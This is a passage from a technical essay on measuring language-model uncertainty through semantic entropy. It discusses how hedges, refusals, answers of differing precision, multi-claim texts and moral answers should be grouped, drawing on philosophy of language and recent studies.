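where the sum runs over the groups c that we get from sorting by content alone. The last term is the average amount by which the hedging varies within a group. Suppose a model answers "Paris" three times, "possibly Paris" three times, "Lyon" twice and "possibly Lyon" twice. Sorted by city, the answers have an entropy of 0.67. Sorted by city and hedge, they have an entropy of 1.37, so about half of the score comes from inconsistent hedging.

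That extra half might still be useful. A model that hedges on some runs may be less reliable than one that never does, so counting hedges could improve the AUROC. But a single total doesn't show which kind of variation produced it, and a user would want to know whether the model alternates between two cities or just phrases one answer in two ways.

### How people read probability words

Combining hedges with entropy would require turning the hedges into numbers, and people don't agree on the numbers. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, described an early case in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Kent later asked the colleagues who had approved this wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

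In *Consistency in Interpretation of Probabilistic Phrases* (1985), David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten found experimentally that each person ranked such phrases in a fairly stable order from one occasion to the next, but that different people ranked them differently. So a reader may interpret the phrases consistently, but on a different scale from the speaker's.

In one test, Xia and colleagues had models choose from a list of verbal expressions and converted the choice into a number, using values from a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider. "Probably" and "likely" both count as 0.7, "highly likely" as 0.9 and "almost certain" as 0.95. But these words don't behave quite like numbers. "Probably not" counts as 0.25, slightly less than the 0.3 it would be if it were the exact opposite of "probably".

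*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single number with a spread of possible readings. It describes each hedged statement by a Beta distribution, a curve over values from 0 to 1 with parameters α and β. The mean, α/(α + β), is the average confidence readers take from the statement. For a given mean, a larger α + β indicates closer agreement among readers. Beta distributions with parameters (7, 3) and (70, 30) both have a mean of 0.7, but their standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.05. A table that lists "probably" as 0.7 can't show that difference. The readers in the paper's dictionary of hedges are language models, however, so the curves don't directly show how much people disagree.

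### Do models hedge when their answers vary?

A hedge could replace sampling, and take less computation, if models hedged mainly on questions where their answers varied. Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva tested this in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). They compared how decisive an answer sounds with how consistently the model repeats it across samples, and called the answer faithful if the two match. The models of the time, including GPT-4, did poorly on this measure.

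In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to describe its whole range of answers in one reply, rather than just hedge. It might say "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris" and then list the other cities it might have named. They scored these summaries with a fill-in-the-blank test called SelfReflect. They took a fresh answer from the model, hid one word, and had a second model predict that word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. The more similar the predictions, the better the summary represents the samples. When they compared summaries known to be good with versions that left out some possibilities and details, the test gave the good ones the better score 94% of the time.

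They then tried 16 models on questions from three sets. The following scores are in thousandths, and lower is better.

| Model | Most likely answer alone | Summary in one pass | Summary after written reasoning | Summary of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |

For these three models, asking for a summary of all the possibilities was worse than asking for a plain answer. Summarising real samples was better than either, and matched the scores of people who did the same job. The plain answer is hard to beat partly because the models often gave the same answer every time, in which case that answer is the ideal summary. The absolute scores are hard to interpret, but the models sometimes expressed doubt that their samples didn't contain and sometimes hid doubt that they did. On 36% of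 the questions, Qwen2.5 72B reasoned its way to a summary with several options although its samples agreed. On 46%, the samples contained several options and a plain answer hid all but one. Four models trained specifically to reason did no better.

Models may use hedges consistently, but with different meanings than people do. For example, a model might write "perhaps" only when its answers hardly vary, and a reader who knew this could still learn from the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. They told each model to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure. They estimated the model's confidence in each sentence as the share of further samples that didn't contradict it, and averaged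 this across the sentences containing each hedge.

The averages were fairly stable within one set of questions but less so between sets. For GPT-5, a hedge's average in one set differed from the model's confidence in individual sentences by 0.11 on new questions from the same set, and by 0.26 on questions from other sets. Different hedges also had similar averages. For GPT-5, their standard deviation was only 16% of their mean, and across models it ranged from 8% to 29%. The models' confidence in single sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1, so near-uniform confidence doesn't explain why the averages were similar.

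In most models, the hedges that went with higher confidence on one set of questions tended to do so on others, but much of this consistency depended on Liu and Cohan counting "no hedge" as one of the expressions. When they removed it, the rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though a much smaller Qwen model showed no drop. In most of the models, the presence of a hedge is informative, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" adds little.

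This study measures confidence by counting contradictions, so it also depends on how a judge reads hedges. "Possibly Paris" and "possibly Lyon" don't contradict each other if "possibly" is part of the content. A judge that read them that way would rate the model fully confident when it was guessing between two cities. The result therefore depends on the judge ignoring the hedge and comparing only the cities.

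### Refusals and "I don't know"

A refusal differs from a hedge because it contains no answer to compare. Farquhar and colleagues assign maximum uncertainty when more than half of the answers are refusals. They apply this rule only to the biographies by GPT-4, because they rarely saw refusals from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Lee and colleagues use a judge that puts all refusals in one group. They also process unknown answers separately before computing entropy, so the grouping instruction alone doesn't determine their scores.

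The two rules give very different results for ten answers that are each either "Paris" or "Unknown". The last column shows a third option, which is to leave the refusals out of the entropy and report their share next to it.

| Refusals out of ten | One group for refusals | Maximum if more than half refuse | Entropy of the rest, and share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, with 0% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0, with 50% |
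| 6 | 0.67 | 2.30 | 0, with 60% |
| 10 | 0 | 2.30 | None, with 100% |

The rule of maximum uncertainty has a sharp threshold, since the sixth refusal alone raises the score from 0.69 to 2.30.

The rule also makes errors because it recognises refusals by the phrases "not available", "not provided", "unknown" and "unclear". Ten answers of "I don't know" would not trigger it, because they contain none of these phrases. "The date of her birth is unknown" does contain one, but it may be a correct statement about the historical record, and a model that repeats it every time is not confabulating. A language model used as a judge could tell these cases apart, but *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites audits in which such judges sometimes split wordy refusals into separate groups.

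It is also doubtful that a refusal shows maximum uncertainty. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) awards one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. If the best answer has probability q of being right, giving it earns 2q − 1 points on average, which is positive only if q is above one half. Under this scoring, a system with 45% confidence in Paris should refuse, although its uncertainty is far from maximal. With a heavier penalty for errors, it should refuse at even higher confidence. A refusal therefore depends on the penalty for a mistake as well as on the model's confidence, so the share of refusals is easier to interpret when reported separately.

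### Grouping by content and reporting hedges separately

Hedges can be treated the same way. A program could remove them, group what is left, and report the entropy along with how often and how strongly the model hedged. Ten answers of "probably Paris" would then be reported as "entropy 0, hedged every time", which distinguishes them from ten answers of "Paris".

Some researchers prevent hedges instead of removing them. Lee and colleagues forbid them in the answering prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for as few words as possible in the biography experiment, partly because its answers were otherwise "highly hedged". This makes grouping easier and may make a model's doubt show up as variation between samples, which entropy can measure. But if users normally see hedged answers, an entropy computed from forced one-word answers describes a slightly different system from the one they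 use.

One could also include the hedge in a single score. If "probably" means 0.7, then ten answers of "probably Paris" leave a probability of 0.3 for everything else. If all of that belongs to one other city, the entropy is 0.61. If "probably" means 0.9, the entropy is 0.33. The score depends on what probability "probably" stands for, which readers dispute, and on how many alternatives share the remainder, which can't be determined from the hedge. Reporting two separate figures avoids both assumptions.

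It is less certain how useful the second figure would be. When Xia and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, the stated confidence reached an average AUROC of only 0.60 on each of two question sets. Having the model judge whether its answer was true reached 0.72 and 0.70. The stated confidence also varied, by an average standard deviation of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on whether they asked for a probability, a certainty or a verbal expression. Spontaneous hedges might do better or worse, but Liu and Cohan's results suggest recording only whether a hedge is present.

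It may be more promising to choose hedges after measuring the uncertainty. Yeh and colleagues' method can start from the meaning groups. If eight of ten answers fall in the largest group, they set α to 8 and β to 2, which gives a confidence of 0.8. They adjust this figure using questions with known answers, look up hedges that convey about the same confidence, and have a language model rewrite the answer with them. Their pipeline improved the match between confidence and accuracy by up to 58% on questions like those used for the adjustment. It counts only the answers in the largest group, so the confidence is the same whether or not the other two answers agree with each other.

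A hedge chosen this way can reflect how useful a fact is as well as how likely it is to be true. Pham and Tran elicit facts from a model in six runs, estimate how likely each fact is to be true, and attach a hedge to each one before the same model writes its answer. They raise the expressed confidence for useful facts and lower it for peripheral ones. With their settings, a fact with a 50% chance of being true gets a confidence of about 67% if it is useful and 20% if it is peripheral. A reader who took the hedge as an estimate of truth would be too confident in the useful fact and not confident enough in the peripheral one.

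Removing hedges can also change an answer's meaning. "It could be Paris, but I really have no idea" is closer to a refusal than to "Paris", and a program that keeps only the city would turn ten such replies into ten firm answers. If someone asks how likely it is to rain, the hedge is the answer, and removing "probably" leaves nothing to compare. If a patient asks whether two drugs are safe to take together, "Yes" and "Probably" may lead to different decisions, so a judge should treat them as different answers.

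## Does a less precise answer say the same as a precise one?

In the BSkyB example from the *Nature* study, the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different in meaning, so it flagged a confabulation where there was probably none. Farquhar and colleagues print three of the model's answers, one with the year and two with the full date. Grouped that way, the answers have an entropy of 0.64. Plain entropy over words, usually the cruder measure, did not flag a confabulation.

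They say that separating the answers would be correct in some contexts, but that the exact day is probably irrelevant in this one. So whether a less precise answer says the same as a precise one depends on the question. A theory of questions from philosophy and linguistics makes this idea exact and gives a transitive relation of sameness. But a program can't use the theory to work out how precise an answer the user wanted, which is much of the difficulty.

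### Questions divide the possibilities

In *Questions* (1958), the philosopher C. L. Hamblin held that to know what a question means is to know what counts as an answer to it, and that the possible answers exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof developed a similar view in *Studies on the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (1984), where a question divides the possible situations into cells, one for each complete answer. "In what year did the service launch?" has a cell for every year, and "On what day did the service launch?" has one for every day.

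An answer leaves a cell open if the answer could still be true in that cell. A complete answer leaves exactly one cell open. A partial answer rules out some cells but leaves more than one open.

This suggests a definition of sameness. Write Q for the question and Q(A) for the set of cells that answer A leaves open. Then A and B say the same thing relative to Q if

Q(A) = Q(B).

The BSkyB answers come out as follows.

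| Question | Cells left open by "1998" | Cells left open by "1 October 1998" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did it launch? | 1 | 1 (the same one) | Same |
| On what day did it launch? | 365 | 1 | Different |

Two-way entailment labels the answers "different" in both rows, because "1998" never entails "1 October 1998". The new relation is also transitive, since it only tests whether two sets are equal, so the order of the answers no longer matters.

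The definition needs two adjustments, the first of which concerns arithmetic. Like strict two-way entailment, the definition would count "112" and "92" as the same answer to 17 × 6, because each rules out every possible situation. To avoid this, the cells must stand for the numbers someone might give, including those that couldn't be correct.

Whether an answer is complete also depends on background knowledge. "The city with the Eiffel Tower" is a complete answer to "Where does she live?" only for someone who knows where the tower is. Groenendijk and Stokhof therefore judge answers relative to what the questioner already knows. A program that groups answers also has to assume some background knowledge, and in practice it uses the judge's.

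### Vague answers, ranges and alternatives

One-way entailment is a poor substitute for this relation. For a given question, A entails B if every cell that A leaves open is also open under B. "Paris" and "Lyon" have no open cell in common, but each entails "a French city", so the looser rule for biographies can put all three in one group.

Ranges and alternatives can link incompatible answers in the same way. The table compares several answers to "In what year did it launch?" with the answer "1998", assuming the judge applies each rule correctly.

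| Answer | Years left open | Same as "1998" relative to the question? | Merged with "1998" by the looser rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 October 1998" | 1998 | Yes | Yes |
| "1998 or 1999" | 2 | No | Yes |
| "Between 1995 and 2000" | 6 | No | Yes |
| "In the 1990s" | 10 | No | Yes |
| "Not in 1999" | All but one | No | Yes |
| "1999" | 1999 | No | No |

"Not in 1999" is the extreme case because every answer that gives a different year entails it. If it came first, the looser rule could put any number of conflicting years in one group.

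The three labels of an NLI model don't help much here. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) notes that "neutral" covers pairs in which the second sentence is more specific than the first and pairs in which it adds unrelated information. "1 October 1998" is more specific than "1998", while "on a Thursday" adds unrelated information, but an NLI model should label both as neutral when "1998" comes first.

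Comparing open cells groups two partial answers together only if they leave exactly the same cells open. This avoids false links, but it counts "between 1995 and 2000" and "between 1995 and 2001" as different, which seems too strict. It is also unclear how to group "around 1998", which has no definite set of open cells.

Partial answers also contain uncertainty that grouping misses. If a model answers "Paris or Lyon" ten times, all the answers match and the entropy is 0, just as it is for ten hedged answers that all name the same city. One could also report the average of ln n, where n is the number of specific possibilities an answer leaves open. This second figure is 0.69 for ten answers of "Paris or Lyon" and 1.79 for ten of "between 1995 and 2000", which leaves six years open. If the model instead answers "Paris" five times and "Lyon" five times, the entropy is 0.69 and the second figure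 is 0.

Lists joined by "and" need different treatment. A model asked which cities someone has lived in might answer "Paris", "Lyon" or "Paris and Lyon". Groenendijk and Stokhof hold that a complete answer to such a question lists every city, so "Paris" means only Paris, and the three answers conflict. Tang and colleagues have a similar rule for database queries. If an ambiguous request could be about fact A or fact B, their judge must put the answers "A only", "B only" and "both" in separate groups.

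But some questions don't ask for a complete list. Someone who asks where to buy a newspaper wants one convenient place. "At the station" and "at the corner shop" may both be right, and a model that alternates between them isn't necessarily unsure of anything. The division into cells works poorly for such questions because their answers don't exclude one another.

### How precise an answer does the question want?

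The question "When did BSkyB launch its digital service?" doesn't specify whether the answer should be a day or a year. Someone writing a short history of television probably wants the year, but a lawyer checking a deadline in a contract could type the same question and want the day.

One remedy is to reword the question. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) suggest changing "When was Mark Bils born?" to "In what year was Mark Bils born?" Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born on 1 December 1958. When they asked ChatGPT the first question in December 2023, its answers included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958, all with the right year but the wrong day. These three answers have an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three answers, when grouped by day, and 0 when grouped by year.

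Both figures are useful, since the model seems to have a stable answer for the year but to be guessing the day. A program could therefore compute the entropy at several levels, such as day, month, year and decade. If every answer gives a full date, the entropy cannot rise from one level to the next coarser one, because that step only merges groups of answers.

However, a low entropy for the year doesn't make "22 March 1958" a safe answer to show the user. Comparing answers only by year ignores the day, which in this case is invented. The answer shown should be no more precise than what the samples agree on.

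Answers of mixed precision complicate this. If nine answers name different years in the twentieth century and a tenth gives only the century, all ten are complete only at the level of centuries, where their entropy is 0. It seems better to choose the level first, compute the entropy of the answers that are complete at that level, and report the share of partial answers separately. For the three printed BSkyB answers, at the level of days, the entropy would then be 0 and the share of partial answers one third.

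A question can also be ambiguous about something other than how precise the answer should be. If asked who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, a model may answer Sterling Holloway, who voiced it in the 1967 film, or Scarlett Johansson, who voiced it in the 2016 one. Both answers are right, but they answer different questions. To find such cases, Tang and colleagues have the model write a clarified question for each candidate answer, then ask it that question ten times. They keep the candidate if it is the most common answer and appears at least six times. A semantic entropy of 0.69 for the original question wouldn't show whether the model was unsure of the facts or unsure which film the user meant.

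To test how much seeing the question helps their comparison model, Hoche and colleagues retrained it on the answers alone. With the best of their scoring rules, AUROC fell for all 18 combinations of model and question set, and the average fell from 0.759 to 0.742. The loss is small, perhaps because a short answer often makes clear what the question was.

Their training method, which relies on marking answers right or wrong, doesn't settle whether answers that differ in precision say the same thing. If "1958" and "1 December 1958" are both marked right for Bils, the comparison model learns to place them together. If "22 March 1958" is marked wrong, the model learns to keep it apart from "1958". Yet both dates fall in 1958, and only someone who knows Bils's birthday could tell the two cases apart.

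### Answering at the level where samples agree

A system can look for the most precise answer that its samples support, instead of deciding whether a year and a date match. Yona and colleagues developed an early version of this idea and a way to test it. Most question sets accept answers at only one level of detail, so a correct but broader answer counts as wrong. They had a language model write broader answers to 12,452 questions, using descriptions from the database Wikidata. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, for example, the accepted answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. When they checked 358 of the answers by hand, all were correct, though some were trivial, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer.

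They score each answer for accuracy and informativeness. An answer is accurate if it matches a correct answer at any level of precision, and its informativeness score falls exponentially with each step towards the broader answers. Their method, DRAG, samples several answers and asks a language model what they have in common. For the three Bils dates, it should produce "1958".

Yona and colleagues tested DRAG on two versions of PaLM 2, an older Google model. With the medium-sized version, ordinary answering produced errors on about half the questions. Both DRAG and prompts that allowed the model to say "I don't know" reduced this to between 35% and 37%. With those prompts, the model refused up to 20% of the questions, compared with about 7% under DRAG. DRAG also produced correct but broader answers to about 20% of the questions. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may be lucky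 guesses, since anyone might guess "Russia" as the birthplace of a person with a Russian name.

They also tried BLEURT, a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. With the larger PaLM 2 model, answers that matched the most precise reference scored 0.83 on average. Correct but broader answers scored 0.28, about the same as wrong ones at 0.26, so this general measure of similarity couldn't distinguish a less precise answer from a false one.

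In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained models to choose the right level of precision. They asked for the dates and places of birth and death of well-known people, and sampled 20 answers to each question. They then trained the model to give the most precise value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported. If the answers were usable but no value had enough support, they trained the model to say "I don't know".

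To weigh precision against error, they score a wrong answer as −1, no answer as 0, and a right answer by how far it narrows the possibilities. For dates, they start from a span of 1,000 years. If a right answer leaves a span of w years, it scores

G = ln(1000/w) / ln(1000 × 365),

which is 1 for the exact day (w = 1/365), 0.54 for the year and 0.36 for the decade. Under this rule, a model that is certain of the year earns 0.54 by giving only the year. If it gives a full date that has probability p of being right, it earns 2p − 1 on average. The full date is therefore the better choice only if p is above 0.77.

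The table below gives the average scores for dates, multiplied by 100. For the third column, Ellinger and Groh left the model unchanged but cut its answers down to one fixed level of precision, the century for the smallest model and the year for the others. They chose the levels that gave the best results on the test questions, which makes this method look better than it is.

| Model | Before training | Cut to a fixed level | After training |
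|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, 1.2 billion parameters | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3, 3 billion | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

All four models improved, but simply removing the day and month would have worked better for the largest one. Results for places were more mixed, and Gemma's score fell slightly. The training carried over to other kinds of question, where all four models tended to give broader answers when they had been less confident before training.

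At any level, samples can agree and still be wrong. All 20 of Gemma's answers put the birth of the chemist Harold Urey in 1898, but he was born in 1893. Ellinger and Groh also leave out answers like "either A or B", because a set of alternatives doesn't fit any of their levels.

Outside dates and places, it is often unclear which of two answers is more precise. Two annotators compared 200 pairs of answers and agreed on 68%. After discussing the rest, they still judged 21 pairs impossible to compare. *Granuscore* (2026) automatically scores the detail of any text, with higher scores for less detail. "He fixed his bike using a rusty wrench" gets 67, and "He fixed his bike using a wrench" gets 73. But if the question is what he fixed, the two sentences give the same answer, so comparing the precision of answers also requires considering the question.

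### Repairs for numbers and dates

Some wrong splits and merges come from how numbers and dates are written. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that NLI models often fail to match "20" with "twenty", but often match two nearby dates, such as "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988". The researchers therefore convert number words to digits and rewrite dates as year-month-day before grouping answers.

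In their instructions to a language model, Lee and colleagues list "1992" and "nineteen ninety-two" as the same answer, but they don't specify whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" refer to the same date.

When Lamb and colleagues mark answers right or wrong, the reference answer determines how precise an answer must be. If the reference answer is only a year, they accept any date in that year, and they check the month and day only if the reference includes them. A program that groups answers for a user has no reference answer, so it has to get the required level of precision from the question or from the user.

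A standard format can also introduce errors. Some date software fills in a missing month and day with default values, which would turn "1998" into a date such as 1 January 1998. Ellinger and Groh's parser avoids this by recording how precise each date is and working out the broader values. From "14 March 1879", it derives March 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century. Places are harder because the name "Munich" doesn't show that the city is in Bavaria, so Ellinger and Groh look places up in Wikidata.

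If measurements can match within a tolerance, sameness is no longer transitive. For example, if a judge treats two distances as the same when they differ by no more than 5 kilometres, 296 matches 300 and 300 matches 304, but 296 doesn't match 304. Rounding to the nearest 10 kilometres restores transitivity, but it separates 304 from 306 while merging 296 with 304. Any fixed set of intervals will separate some close answers in this way.

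### Long answers with many claims

Comparing whole biographies works badly because a biography answers many questions at once. Suppose two versions cover the same ten facts, and each fact has a 95% chance of matching, independently of the others. The versions would match completely only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With 20 facts, the figure is 36%. Almost any long answer would look uncertain, and the uncertainty score wouldn't show which facts were in doubt.

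Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a new version of a sentence may be about the person's family when the old one was about their profession. The measure would then count a change of topic as uncertainty about the facts.

In the biography experiment, the solution was to give each claim six questions of its own and have GPT-4 answer each one three times. The questions must not include the claim's specific facts. The program computes an entropy for each question and averages the six to get the claim's score.

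The questions make claims and short answers comparable. In a made-up example, the claim is "She was born in Vienna in 1912" and the question is "Where was she born?" The answer "Vienna" doesn't entail the whole claim, so strict two-way entailment would separate them, even though both rule out every birthplace except Vienna. Farquhar and colleagues use their looser rule here, which correctly merges the two. It would also merge "in Austria" with the claim, which is harder to justify if the question asks for a city.

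Semantic entropy detected false claims better overall than two alternatives. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other, a version of P(True), showed the model its own sampled answers before asking about the claim. But once the system rejected the most doubtful 20% or more of the claims, P(True) gave slightly better accuracy on the rest. The test covered only 150 claims from 21 biographies, so small differences like this are weak evidence.

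In every case, Farquhar and colleagues agreed with how the model had split the text. They say the questions were the main source of errors, because some were poorly targeted or missed an obvious part of the claim. A claim can then get a low score because no question tested its doubtful part.

Averaging can hide a doubtful part of a claim even when a question does test it. Suppose one of the six questions asks when she was born, and the new answers are 1912, 1915 and 1908. Together with the original claim, they form groups of two, one and one, with an entropy of 1.04. If the other five questions all get consistent answers, the claim's average is only 0.17. Using the highest of the six entropies would reveal the doubt about the year, but one badly worded question could then make a sound claim look uncertain.

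The procedure also takes a lot of computation. The biographies averaged about seven claims each, so checking one biography takes about 43 questions and 130 new answers, plus comparisons between the answers.

Splitting a text into claims can also lose the connections between them. "She left Vienna because she had lost her post" might become "She left Vienna" and "She had lost her post". Both claims could be true even if she left for another reason. Unless one of the questions asks why she left, the score won't reflect any doubt about the reason.

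## When do two answers to a moral question say the same thing?

When someone asks a model for a moral or political opinion, its reasons can matter as much as its verdict. Two answers can reach the same verdict for different reasons, describe the same act in approving or disapproving words, or set out several views and endorse none. Two-way entailment treats nearly all of these as differences in meaning, while most studies of models' moral opinions compare only verdicts. Comparing verdicts is usually the better place to start, but the uncertainty score then depends heavily on how one treats answers that give no verdict.

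### Eight answers about meat

Suppose a model answers "Is it wrong to eat meat?" eight times. Two answers say yes because animals suffer, and two say yes because of the climate. Two say it depends on how the animals lived. The last two describe the arguments on both sides without taking a side.

| What counts as a difference | Sizes of the groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, with the last four answers together as "no verdict" | 4, 4 | 0.69 |
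| Also whether an answer says "it depends" or only describes both sides | 4, 2, 2 | 1.04 |
| Also the reason for saying yes | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.39 |

The finest grouping gives twice the entropy of the coarsest, and all three are defensible.

Strict two-way entailment gives 1.39, because a claim about suffering doesn't entail one about the climate. The looser rule for biographies gives the same result for these eight answers. But a ninth answer of just "Yes" would match all four longer yes answers, so the groups would depend on the order of the answers, as with "Paris", "France" and "Lyon".

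The theory of questions from the previous section supports grouping answers by their verdict. A yes-or-no question has two cells, and all four yes answers leave the same cell open. An answer that describes both sides leaves both cells open. "It depends" is harder to place. If the question means "Is it always wrong?", then "it depends" amounts to no. If the user is asking about their own dinner, it is a partial answer that needs more information. Two "it depends" answers can also differ in what they depend on, such as how the animal lived or whether the person has other food.

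Putting all "yes" answers in one group ignores differences in their reasons, which matter when the user has a follow-up question. Chicken causes much lower emissions than beef, but it takes many more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat. Someone who accepts the climate argument therefore has a reason to switch from beef to chicken, while someone who accepts the argument from suffering may have a reason not to.

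Reasons can be grouped more or less finely. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) classifies models' reasons by whether they appeal to consequences or to duties and rules. Suffering and climate change are both consequences, so under this scheme the four yes answers would form one group again and the entropy would return to 1.04. An answer that animals have a right to life would go in a separate group.

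In an example from *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a model judged in five languages whether a trainer's excuse was acceptable. It accepted the excuse in every language except Arabic. In Chinese and English it pointed to overwork and the need for rest, but in Russian it described the trainer as inefficient. Comparing only the verdicts would miss that difference.

### Can one moral answer entail another?

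Strict entailment holds only between sentences that can be true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, non-cognitivists hold that moral statements have no truth conditions, so they cannot be true or false, and that they typically express attitudes such as disapproval rather than beliefs. Expressivism is the modern form of this view.

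The best-known argument for non-cognitivism starts from a point G. E. Moore made. A listener can accept any fact about eating meat, such as that it makes animals suffer, and still sensibly ask whether eating meat is wrong. So "wrong" doesn't seem to mean the same as any factual description. Non-cognitivists concluded that moral words don't describe anything, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012). Their view also explains why we expect people who sincerely call meat-eating wrong to feel some reluctance to eat meat.

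According to expressivism, two moral answers say the same thing if they express the same attitude. All four yes answers express disapproval of eating meat, which supports grouping them together. But the answers about suffering also express disapproval of causing suffering, so expressivism doesn't rule out a finer grouping.

The main difficulty for expressivists is the Frege–Geach problem, a version of Geach's objection about words like "probably". A speaker can say "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" without disapproving of lying. Yet together with "Lying is wrong", this sentence implies that getting your brother to lie is wrong, so "wrong" must mean the same in both sentences. Expressivists' proposed solutions include hybrid theories, on which a moral sentence expresses both a belief and an attitude.

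A program that groups answers can mostly avoid this dispute because it uses the everyday sense of entailment, and people draw inferences from moral sentences all the time. Expressivism is therefore a bigger problem for the strict definition of entailment than for grouping answers in practice.

### Approving and disapproving words

Calling an act "wrong" evaluates it but gives little idea of what it was like. Philosophers call words like "cruel" thick because applying them seems to involve both evaluation and description, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. If one answer calls a farming method cruel and another says that it causes animals severe pain to save money, it isn't obvious whether they say the same thing.

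John McDowell's "disentangling argument", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) discusses, gives a reason to doubt that "cruel" can be split into a factual part ("causes severe pain") and an evaluative part ("and that is bad") to be compared separately. A joke, a silence and a beating can all be cruel, and they have little in common apart from what makes us condemn them. Someone who didn't understand the condemnation couldn't work out from a factual description which new cases the word covers. If that is right, no neutral paraphrase will match "cruel" in every case.

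Other philosophers think that speakers convey the evaluation by using a word like "cruel", but that it isn't part of the word's meaning. This would explain why someone can say "The joke was cruel, and all the better for it" without contradicting themselves. On this view, a neutral description and a disapproving one could have the same meaning, even though only one would offend.

The question again helps more than the theory in deciding which answers to group. "The estate tax" and "the death tax" name the same tax, so they should go together if a user asks which tax a law abolished. But a researcher studying whether a model writes about taxes in a slanted way needs to measure the choice between those two names.

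### What if two speakers mean different things by "just"?

Suppose one answer calls an inheritance tax just and another calls it unjust. "Just" may mean "gives people an equal start" in the first answer and "leaves people the property they rightfully acquired" in the second. If so, do the answers disagree, or is one word being used for two things?

R. M. Hare gave an influential argument that people can mean the same thing by "good" even when they apply it to different things. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, retell his story of a missionary who reaches an island where people also use "good" as their general word of praise. The missionary applies it to the meek and gentle, while the islanders apply it to bold people who collect many scalps. If the word meant different things in the two languages, they would be talking past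 each other, but they clearly disagree about how to live. Hare concluded that "good" has the same meaning for both, and that this meaning lies in commending things.

Plunkett and Sundell accept that the two sides disagree but deny that they must therefore mean the same thing by their words. People can also disagree about how to use a word. For example, two people who know all the facts about chess might dispute whether it is a "sport", because sports receive public money. Each argues for their own sense of the word by using it that way. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, and think many moral disputes work this way without the speakers noticing. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that such negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Even so, if such negotiation is possible, disagreement alone does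 not show that two people mean the same thing.

*Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Sodoma, 2021) applies the idea to an example close to the one about meat. Many moral relativists hold that "Eating animals is morally wrong" means that it is wrong by some set of moral standards, usually the speaker's. The best argument for this view is that disputes between communities with different norms often persist even when neither side has made an obvious mistake. But if one speaker means "wrong by standards S₁" and the other means "not wrong by standards S₂", both can be right, and they no longer seem to disagree. Sodoma argues that they can still disagree through metalinguistic negotiation, by disputing which standards to use.

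This matters for sampled answers because a language model learns from text by people with many different standards. It might answer "yes" by a standard of animal rights on one run and by a standard of total happiness on another. If the relativists are right, these answers differ in content, as "the first floor" does in British and American English, but any program would count them as the same. A "yes" and a "no" given by different standards could also both be true.

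Sodoma, following Plunkett and Sundell, defines disagreement in a way that doesn't depend on shared meaning. Two people disagree if neither could adopt the other's attitude without becoming incoherent. This is a good reason to put "yes" and "no" in separate groups, whatever each answer means by "wrong". But disagreement alone can't define the groups, because an answer that only describes both sides conflicts with neither "yes" nor "no".

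### How studies turn free answers into positions

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) measured moral consistency in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* by giving 28 models 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian. Neither action was clearly better in the other 680, such as one where a terminally ill mother asks for help to die. The researchers put each scenario in six forms, using three phrasings and two orders of the actions, and sampled five or ten answers to each form. They then used rules to match every answer to one of the two actions. They note that the entropy over actions corresponds to the semantic entropy of Kuhn and colleagues.

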